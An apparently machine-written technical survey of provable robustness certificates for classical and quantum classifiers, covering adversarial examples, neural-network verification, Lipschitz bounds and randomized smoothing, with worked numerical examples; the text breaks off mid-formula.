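# Provable robustness certificates for classifiers, classical and quantum

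## What a robustness certificate says, and the concepts behind it

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. A robustness certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that the classifier returns the same class for every other input within a stated distance. The subject grew out of computer security, because tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make an otherwise accurate classifier fail. Researchers first computed certificates from a neural network's weights, and later from a classifier's votes under random noise. Around 2020 they began computing them for classifiers that run on quantum computers. The proofs for noisy classifiers and for quantum classifiers both rest on the statistical theory of how reliably anyone can tell two sources of data apart.

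### Adversarial examples and the defenses that failed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a deep network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network misclassify it. Their search was only approximate, but for every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Much larger random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

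The difference between chosen and random changes appears even in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an attacker can use the sign of each weight to choose which way to change its pixel, so that all the small effects add up. With 784 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.13 in the worst direction moves the total by 0.13 × 0.1 × 784, or about 10.2. The same changes with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move it by about 0.36. The worst-case effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical random effect grows only with its square root. In their test, a linear model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel.

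Many proposed defenses followed, but most were later defeated. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses, none with a proof of robustness, that one leading conference had accepted that year. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a change of the input raises the error fastest. Seven of the nine defenses interfered with the gradient, either by inserting a step with no usable derivative or by adding randomness, but did not remove the adversarial examples. The paper's attacks substituted a smooth approximation for the step or averaged over the randomness, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, was more effective. One such network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, under changes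 of 0.031 per pixel.

Defenses kept failing even after their inventors had tested them against attacks designed with the defense in mind. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defenses that had been tested this way. Athalye and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. The case for certificates is that a proof can show this, whereas a list of failed attacks cannot, however long it is. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle of defenses and attacks that break them, and adds that certificates from random noise typically cover changes too small for the eye to notice and take considerable computation.

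### Scores, distances and radii

Most classifiers compute a score f_i(x) for each class i = 1, …, C and predict the class F(x) with the largest score. The margin is the gap between the largest score and the second largest. A perturbation changes the prediction only if it closes the margin, so much of the work on certificates consists of bounding how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes.

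The size of a perturbation depends on how it is measured. The l2 distance between two images is the Euclidean length of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest change in any single pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an l2 distance of 1 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The two distances can differ widely for the same change. For example, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.25 and an l2 distance of 0.25 × 28 = 7. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance it uses and the size of the image.

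The certified radius of an input is the distance within which a certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same. It can be smaller than the true robust radius, which is the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius because it finds such an input, while a certificate gives a lower bound. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks as overestimating robustness and certificates as underestimating it.

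Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten test images correctly, and five of those eight have a certified radius of at least 0.5, including two with a radius of at least 1. Clean accuracy is 80%, and certified accuracy is 50% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 1. A misclassified image doesn't count toward either measure, even if its certified radius is 3.

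### A linear classifier, worked out

For a linear classifier with two classes one can read the exact radius off a formula. The classifier computes w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b a constant, and returns one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where the result is zero: a line in two dimensions, a flat sheet in more. The robust radius of x in l2 is its distance to that boundary,

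R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input is x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and the length of w is 5, so R = 5/5 = 1. The worst perturbation of length 1 points directly opposite to w and moves x to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. No perturbation shorter than 1 changes the prediction.

In l-infinity, the attacker may move both coordinates by the full amount, so the weights add without squaring and the radius is 5 / (3 + 4), about 0.71. Multiplying w and b by ten would raise the score to 50 but leave both radii unchanged, so a large score alone is not evidence of robustness.

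*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses linear classifiers to distinguish robustness from ease of certification. A linear classifier is always easy to certify, but if its inputs lie close to the decision boundary, the certificates cover only tiny perturbations. A deep network may resist every known attack even when there is no practical way to prove that it is robust.

### Sound, complete and tight

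A certification method is sound if it never issues a false certificate, and complete if it certifies every input that is robust at the radius in question. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a method that never certifies anything is sound. Most fast methods are sound but incomplete. When they fail to certify an input, either an adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose to rule one out. Methods based on random sampling are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, because an unlucky sample can lead to a false certificate.

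A bound is tight if no larger bound can be proved from the same information about the classifier. Suppose we know only that the margin at x is 2 and that it shrinks by at most 1 per unit of distance. The prediction is then safe up to distance 2. This bound is tight because a classifier whose margin shrinks at the full rate satisfies both conditions and fails just beyond 2. A classifier with a margin of 2 everywhere also satisfies them but never fails, so its true radius is infinite. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the classifier. The linear formula above uses the classifier's complete description, so it returns the exact radius.

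Soundness also depends on how the proof models the classifier. Proofs usually assume that the network computes with real numbers, but computers round. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They used such differences to build networks that behave differently during verification and in use.

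Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for a certifier that had passed formal verification. With normally trained networks, false certificates appeared only at l2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to be of interest. Murray then tampered with an MNIST network by adding a constant of one million inside it and subtracting its effect at the output. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The tampered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of those a search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The difference between exact and rounded arithmetic therefore looks negligible for an honestly trained network, but it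 matters when the user has no reason to trust whoever supplied the weights.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighborhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Every input then receives a certificate, but none of the certificates is useful. They also stress that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate, so having one is not evidence that an input is genuine.

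Certified accuracy removes part of this problem, since it counts only correct predictions. With ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would score 10% at every radius. But the correct label may also change within the radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an l-infinity radius of 0.4. They altered digits within that radius so that people would read them as other digits, first with an algorithm and then by hand. Because of its certified robustness, the network mostly kept predicting the original labels. It agreed with human readers on 60% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the handmade ones. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only up to the distance at which the correct label changes, and no simple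 distance measure reliably identifies that point for images.

### A classifier as a test between two distributions

A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding which of two probability distributions produced an observation. One distribution is the null hypothesis, the default assumption, and the other is the alternative. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error is accepting it when the alternative is true.

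Suppose the observation is a single number z. It follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 under the null hypothesis and at 1 under the alternative. The rule "reject the null if z is above 1.28" makes a type I error 10% of the time and a type II error 61% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes both error rates 31%. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result, no rule with a type I error rate of 10% can have a type II error rate below 61% here. If the centers were 3 apart, the rule with threshold 1.28 would have a type II error rate of only 4%.

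Now consider a classifier that receives its input with random noise added. The noisy versions of the clean input follow one distribution, and those of the perturbed input follow a shifted copy of it. Suppose the classifier returns class A for 90% of the noisy versions of the clean input. We can use the classifier as a hypothesis test, where returning A accepts that the input was clean and returning any other class rejects it. The test's type I error is 10%, and its type II error is the probability that the classifier returns A for noisy versions of the perturbed input.

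If the perturbation shifts the input by one standard deviation of the noise, every test with a type I error of 10% has a type II error of at least 61%. The classifier is such a test, whatever its internal workings, so it must return A at least 61% of the time on the perturbed input, and a majority vote over noisy copies still returns A. A shift of three standard deviations makes the clean and perturbed inputs easier to distinguish, so the guaranteed share falls to 4%. That no longer guarantees a majority, although the particular classifier may still return A most of the time. These figures apply to images of any size because, with equal noise in every pixel, only the component along the perturbation helps to distinguish the two distributions.

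### States and measurements on one qubit

A quantum classifier needs no added noise because its measurement outcomes are already random. Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020) built their certificates on this fact in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*. One qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, is enough to introduce the terms.

A qubit can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩, or in a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring it yields 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². A convenient family of states is

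cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + sin(θ/2)|1⟩,

which runs from |0⟩ at θ = 0° to |1⟩ at θ = 180°. At θ = 60° the measurement yields 0 with probability 0.75. One run gives one outcome and does not reveal a or b, so an experimenter has to repeat the preparation and the measurement many times to estimate the probabilities. Each such run is a shot.

States of this kind are pure, which means that they describe the qubit completely. A mixed state describes a qubit about which something is unknown, for instance one that a device prepares as |0⟩ or |1⟩ by a coin toss. Both kinds can be represented by a density operator, a matrix usually written ρ or σ. The coin-toss state has ½ in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, while the pure state at θ = 90° has ½ in all four entries. Measuring for 0 or 1 gives even odds for both states. If we instead measure whether the qubit is in the θ = 90° state or the state orthogonal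 to it, the pure state gives the same answer every time, while the coin-toss state still gives even odds. In general, the probability of an outcome is Tr(Πρ), where the matrix Π represents the outcome and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Fidelity and trace distance both measure how close two quantum states are. Fidelity, F, is their overlap. For pure states |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩, F = |⟨ψ|φ⟩|², which is 1 for identical states and 0 for orthogonal ones. Infidelity is 1 − F. For mixed states the formula is F(ρ, σ) = (Tr √(√ρ σ √ρ))², which reduces to the simpler one when both states are pure. Trace distance, T, is the most that the probability of any measurement outcome can differ between the two states. For pure states, T² = 1 − F.

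The state |0⟩ and the state at θ = 60° have fidelity 0.75 and trace distance 0.5. Measuring whether the qubit is 0 or 1 shows only part of that difference, since outcome 0 has probability 1 for |0⟩ and 0.75 for the other state. The best possible measurement has an outcome with probability 0.25 for |0⟩ and 0.75 for the other state, a difference of 0.5.

Two states can be told apart with certainty only if some measurement outcome always occurs for one and never for the other, which requires a trace distance T of 1. Pure states have a trace distance of 1 only if their fidelity is 0, so no measurement can distinguish two non-orthogonal pure states with certainty. In a hypothesis test between two states, the type I and type II error probabilities add up to at least 1 − T, which is 0.5 here. Two different digital images, however, can always be distinguished in principle, so a certificate from hypothesis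 testing needs added noise in the classical case.

Weber and colleagues define a quantum classifier as a circuit applied to an input state, followed by a measurement with one outcome for each class. The probability of each outcome is the score of its class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In practice, this is the class whose outcome occurs most often over many shots. The input may be quantum data or an ordinary image encoded as a quantum state.

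The simplest example is a classifier that measures one qubit repeatedly, with no circuit before the measurement, and returns the more frequent of 0 and 1. For the input |0⟩, the prediction is 0. For any other state, the probability of outcome 0 equals the state's fidelity with |0⟩, so the prediction stays 0 as long as that fidelity is above ½. An input at θ = 60° on the Bloch sphere is also classified as 0, but it is only 30° from the decision boundary at θ = 90°, and its fidelity with the nearest boundary state is 0.93.

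## Certificates computed from the network itself: exact verification, relaxations and Lipschitz bounds

A formula gives the exact radius of a linear classifier, but a neural network alternates linear layers with a nonlinear function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive (active) and 0 otherwise (inactive). If we knew which ReLUs were active, the network would reduce to a linear function and be easy to certify. But a perturbation can switch ReLUs on and off, and n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Since 2017, researchers have searched these combinations cleverly, replaced the ReLUs with simpler bounds, or built networks whose scores can only change slowly as the input changes.

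### Exact verification

A verifier decides whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output, such as a different class. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive states.

Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear constraints. It assigns a value to every unit, at first allowing a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, and then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem only when the same ReLU has needed repair five times, creating one case with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, so splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough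 to fix the states of all the rest. The running time still grew steeply with the size of the region. For one input, a proof of robustness took 6 seconds at an l-infinity radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", has at least one true part. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

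1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up this expression over n clauses can output n only if some choice of variables satisfies all of them. (Additional ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof. They showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of inputs, so the difficulty lies in determining which ReLUs are active.

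NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the problem as a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that, for all allowed perturbations, the input x of a ReLU stays between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. In both cases it behaves linearly. Otherwise the program needs a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints on the output y:

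y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and a = 0 forces y = 0. Only ReLUs that can switch need such a variable, so tighter bounds l and u can reduce the number of variables. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all valid images instead of the small neighborhood in question, the average time per MNIST image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex and handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier, at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified the other 95.62%.

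### Intervals and straight lines

Incomplete methods avoid the search by computing bounds that hold for all combinations at once. A classifier with one input x and two ReLUs is enough to see how they work. Class A always scores 0.8, and the score of class B is

B(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

Let the input be x = 0 and the perturbation at most 1, so the perturbed input can be anywhere from −1 to 1. B(x) is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there. The prediction is therefore always A, with a margin of at least 0.3. We can see this from a sketch because the network has only two ReLUs, but a large network requires a calculation.

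Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible value through each step:

- The first ReLU receives values between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1.
- The second ReLU receives values between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output is between 0 and 0.5.
- The difference is at most 1 − 0 = 1.

This bound is above 0.8, so it gives no certificate. It is loose because the last step combines an output of 1 from the first ReLU, which requires x = 1, with an output of 0 from the second, which requires x to be at most 0.5. Intervals track the range of each unit but not the dependence of both units on the same x. In a deep network, this slack can accumulate from layer to layer.

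Linear bounds preserve some of this dependence. If the input of a ReLU can range from l below 0 to u above 0, its graph lies below the straight line that joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). It also lies above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the first ReLU is at most 0.5x + 0.5, and the second is at least α(x − 0.5). Subtracting gives

B(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − α(x − 0.5).

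For α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 for every x. This is below 0.8, so it certifies class A.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, applied such lines to every ReLU that can switch in a deep network. Finding the best bound would mean solving a large linear program for each image, but they showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid bound, though not always the best one. To reduce computation, they made each lower line parallel to the upper one. In the example, this sets α to 0.25 for the second ReLU and gives a bound of 0.875, which is better than the interval bound but not good enough for a certificate. CROWN, a related method, also carries linear bounds through the network. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten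 the bound, and would find the slope of 0.5 here.

### Branch and bound

Suppose class A scores only 0.6. The prediction is still robust, because B never exceeds 0.5, but even the best slope gives a bound of 0.75. Branch and bound deals with such cases by splitting on a ReLU and bounding each half separately. If the first ReLU is inactive, then x is at most 0 and B(x) cannot exceed 0. If it is active, its output is exactly x, and

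B(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5),

which is 0.5 for α = 1. Both bounds are below 0.6, so one split is enough for a certificate. If a bound had stayed too high, the method would have split that half again. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the problem is linear and a solver can settle it exactly. The method is therefore complete, although the number of splits may grow exponentially. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as another instance of the same scheme.

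The leading verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which bounds many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. It builds the condition of each split, such as "x is at least 0", into the linear bounds. It came first in the field's annual competition in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that used CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without branching or a graphics processor, produced only 544 proofs.

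Most of the networks were small. The vision transformers had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it was used in just 18 questions, some of which allowed only one pixel to change.

The competition also exposed faulty software. The organizers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one. They still counted 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. Users can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to trust the verifier when it reports that none exists. Ladner and colleagues therefore say that a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs.

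### Training against the bound

A verifier cannot certify more robustness than the network has. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far its scores on the training images are from the correct answers. Adversarial training reduces the loss on attacked images, whereas certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss over all allowed perturbations. Wong and Kolter used their linear bound to train an MNIST network this way, and proved that no perturbation of l-infinity size up to 0.1 could raise its test error above 5.8%.

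The cheapest upper bound comes from interval arithmetic, and training against it goes by the name of interval bound propagation. Because intervals are looser than linear bounds, one might expect worse results. In practice, networks trained with intervals often reach a higher certified accuracy. One reason is that the slack depends on the weights, and training changes the weights. The function B from the example can also be written as

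B(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)).

Here the inner ReLU returns values between 0 and 1. The outer ReLU receives values between −0.5 and 0.5 and returns values between 0 and 0.5, so B(x) lies between 0 and 0.5, which is its exact range. The function is the same and still uses two ReLUs, but the intervals no longer have any slack. Training against interval bounds penalizes slack as well as real sensitivity, so it favors weights like these.

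This shows why a loose bound need not hurt training, but it doesn't explain why one can work better than a tighter bound. The usual explanation is that interval bounds are easier to optimize because they change continuously with the weights and have simple gradients. Some tighter relaxations switch abruptly between different lines as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to minimize. The best bound for checking a finished network may therefore not be the best one for training it.

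Keeping the intervals narrow also restricts what a network can learn, so it tends to lower clean accuracy. The recent method MTL-IBP therefore minimizes a weighted sum of the adversarial loss and the interval loss, and a stronger verifier then computes the final proof. Kaulen trained six such networks for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks, a standard and a wider one for each l-infinity radius.

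| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At the smaller radius, we do not know whether the standard network or the wide one is more robust. More images have been verified as robust for the standard network, but if all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would score higher, at 74.6% against 72.6%. Better training now produces networks that even the leading verifier cannot fully assess in a reasonable time.

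### The Lipschitz certificate

A different approach needs no search at all and only one pass through the network per image. Instead of bounding the scores around each input separately, it relies on a single number for the whole network. A score function f has Lipschitz constant L in l2 if

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L·‖δ‖₂

for every input x and every perturbation δ. In words, the list of scores never moves more than L times as far as the input.

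Let m be the margin between the top score, for class A, and the score of another class B. If a perturbation changes the two scores by d_A and d_B, the margin changes by d_A − d_B. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of this difference is at most √2 times the length of the whole list of score changes, which is itself at most L·‖δ‖₂. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The smallest margin is the one to the runner-up, and with m standing for that margin, no class can overtake A as long as

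‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2·L).

For a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is 1/√2, or about 0.707. The margin is divided by √2 instead of 2 because the smallest change to the scores that closes it lowers the higher score by 0.5 and raises the other by 0.5, a distance of √(0.25 + 0.25) = 1/√2. The bound is tight. For example, a classifier that uses its two inputs as its two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At the input (1, 0), its margin is 1 and the nearest point on the decision boundary, (0.5, 0.5), is exactly 1/√2 away.

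Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that, as with the linear classifier, large scores alone do not give a large radius, because rescaling the scores changes the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but this margin fell to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least about 100. The other network had a constant of at most 1 by design and a certified radius of 0.24. By the formula above, a margin of only about 0.34 is enough to certify that radius.

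### Why multiplying layer constants fails, and how orthogonal layers help

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but an upper bound, which is also a valid L, is easy to compute by multiplying the constants of the layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

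This product is usually far too large in ordinary networks, because it is computed as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. With ten such pairs, the product is 2²⁰, about a million, while the true constant is still 1. For a margin of 1, the certified radius is 0.707 with the true constant but less than a millionth with the product. Wong and Kolter found that bounds from layer norms were typically many orders of magnitude worse than their linear ones.

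Even this crude bound requires care, because the power method, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large, so the resulting certificates may be false.

The fix is to build the network from layers that stretch all directions equally. The matrix W of an orthogonal layer satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. The squared length of Wx is then xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx, so the layer preserves the length of every vector. Composing orthogonal layers gives another orthogonal layer, so the product of their Lipschitz constants, which is 1, is also their exact combined constant. Any remaining slack in the bound comes from the nonlinear functions between the layers.

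Ordinary training would soon destroy this property, so the weights need a form that guarantees it. One option that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) describe in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* is the Cayley transform. It starts from a matrix B whose transpose is −B and computes

W = (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, B has the rows (0, −b) and (b, 0), with a single free number b. Setting b = 0 gives no rotation, and b = 2 gives a quarter turn. Training can change b freely, and the layer remains a rotation throughout. A simpler option adds a penalty to the loss that pulls the weights toward orthogonality, but then the constant is only approximately 1, and a certificate needs a strict bound.

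ReLUs cause a separate problem by discarding part of the signal. Suppose a network should compute |x| with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its first layer, also of constant 1, can map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). A ReLU then sets the negative entry to 0, and the most that a last layer of constant 1 can recover equally for both signs of x is |x|/2. The score now changes half as fast as it could, which halves the margin and therefore the certified radius. The activation function GroupSort instead sorts the two entries, which preserves the length of the vector they form, so the last layer can recover |x| exactly. Brau and colleagues note that ReLUs also work if each layer adds its result to its input, as in residual networks.

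Even when the Lipschitz constant L is 1, training has to enlarge the margins. One common method subtracts √2·L·ε from the score of the correct class before computing the loss, where ε is the desired radius. The loss can then be low only if the margins are large enough to certify that radius.

By 2026 a design called LipNeXt had extended this approach to networks with billions of parameters. The approach's main limitation is with transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their central operation, attention, multiplies terms that all depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast and it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions of attention that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

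## Randomized smoothing: from a loose bound in 2018 to a tight one in 2019

A small Lipschitz constant requires special layers and training. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because the added noise makes the class probabilities change slowly with the input. Given a base classifier f and an input x, the method adds to every pixel an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class A that f returns most often for such noisy copies of x. The runner-up is class B, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities that f returns A and B for a noisy copy. Between 2018 and 2019, better proofs more than tripled the radius that researchers could certify from the same p_A, p_B and σ.

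### Why the network can stay a black box

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and a perturbation δ moves the center of the cloud to x + δ. As in the earlier hypothesis test, f cannot distinguish the two clouds better than the best possible test. If the clouds overlap heavily, f cannot return A often for one and rarely for the other.

The overlap depends only on σ and the length of δ. The proof depends on f only through p_A and p_B, which anyone who can run f can estimate by counting. So f can be a convolutional network, a transformer whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, or a remote service that returns only a label.

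The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. In ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, each photograph has 150,528 values at 224 by 224 pixels and three colors. Noise with σ = 0.5 therefore has a length of about 194, while the certified radii at this noise level stay below 2. The base classifier has to recognize very noisy images, and it usually learns this only if its training images contain similar noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.5. The correct class won a certifiable majority for 0.4% of the images with ordinary training and 56.5% with training on noisy images.

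### The first bound, from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone's record. It requires enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and called their method PixelDP. A randomized procedure M satisfies their definition if, for all images x and x′ within a distance L of each other and every set S of outputs,

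P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + γ.

The smaller ε and γ are, the less the output depends on which of the two images went in. (γ is usually written δ, but here δ already stands for the perturbation.) Whatever a network computes from the output of M satisfies the same inequality, so adding the noise before the network is enough.

Applied to class A, the inequality shows that its probability for the perturbed image is at least (p_A − γ)/e^ε. Applied to class B with the two images exchanged, it shows that the probability of B is at most e^ε·p_B + γ. Class A therefore stays ahead if

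p_A > e^(2ε)·p_B + (1 + e^ε)·γ.

It remains to find ε and γ for a given amount of noise. Lecuyer and colleagues used a standard formula, which holds for ε up to 1:

σ = L·√(2 ln(1.25/γ)) / ε.

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the largest distance that passes the test is about 0.195, reached at ε = 0.95 and γ = 0.064. The right side of the condition is then 0.669 + 0.230 = 0.899, just below p_A.

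This was enough for the first certificates on ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise into a small separate network in front of an existing classifier, so they did not have to train the large network from scratch. They reached a certified accuracy of about 60% at an l2 radius of 0.1.

Most of the loss comes from the formula for the noise. At a distance of 0.195 and with ε = 0.95, an exact calculation for the normal distribution gives γ as about 0.0015 instead of 0.064. The restriction to ε ≤ 1 also limits the radius to 0.57σ, even if f returns A for every noisy copy.

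### Total variation and Rényi divergence

Setting ε to 0 in the definition of differential privacy leaves only γ, and the smallest γ that works is the total variation distance. This is the most that the probability of any set of outcomes can differ between two distributions, and trace distance is its quantum counterpart. The standard formula cannot use ε = 0, since it would require infinite noise, but the exact value is easy to compute. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse function, so that Φ(1.28) = 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Two clouds whose centers are a distance d apart have a total variation distance of

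2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

The perturbation can take at most this much probability from A and give at most this much to B. The prediction is safe while twice this distance is less than p_A − p_B, which gives the radius

2σ·Φ⁻¹(½ + (p_A − p_B)/4).

In the example this is 2 × 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.7), about 0.52. PixelDP's condition, with ε = 0 and the exact γ, would therefore have certified a radius more than 2.5 times the published one.

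Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved on PixelDP with a different measure, the Rényi divergence. For two distributions P and Q and a number α above 1, it is

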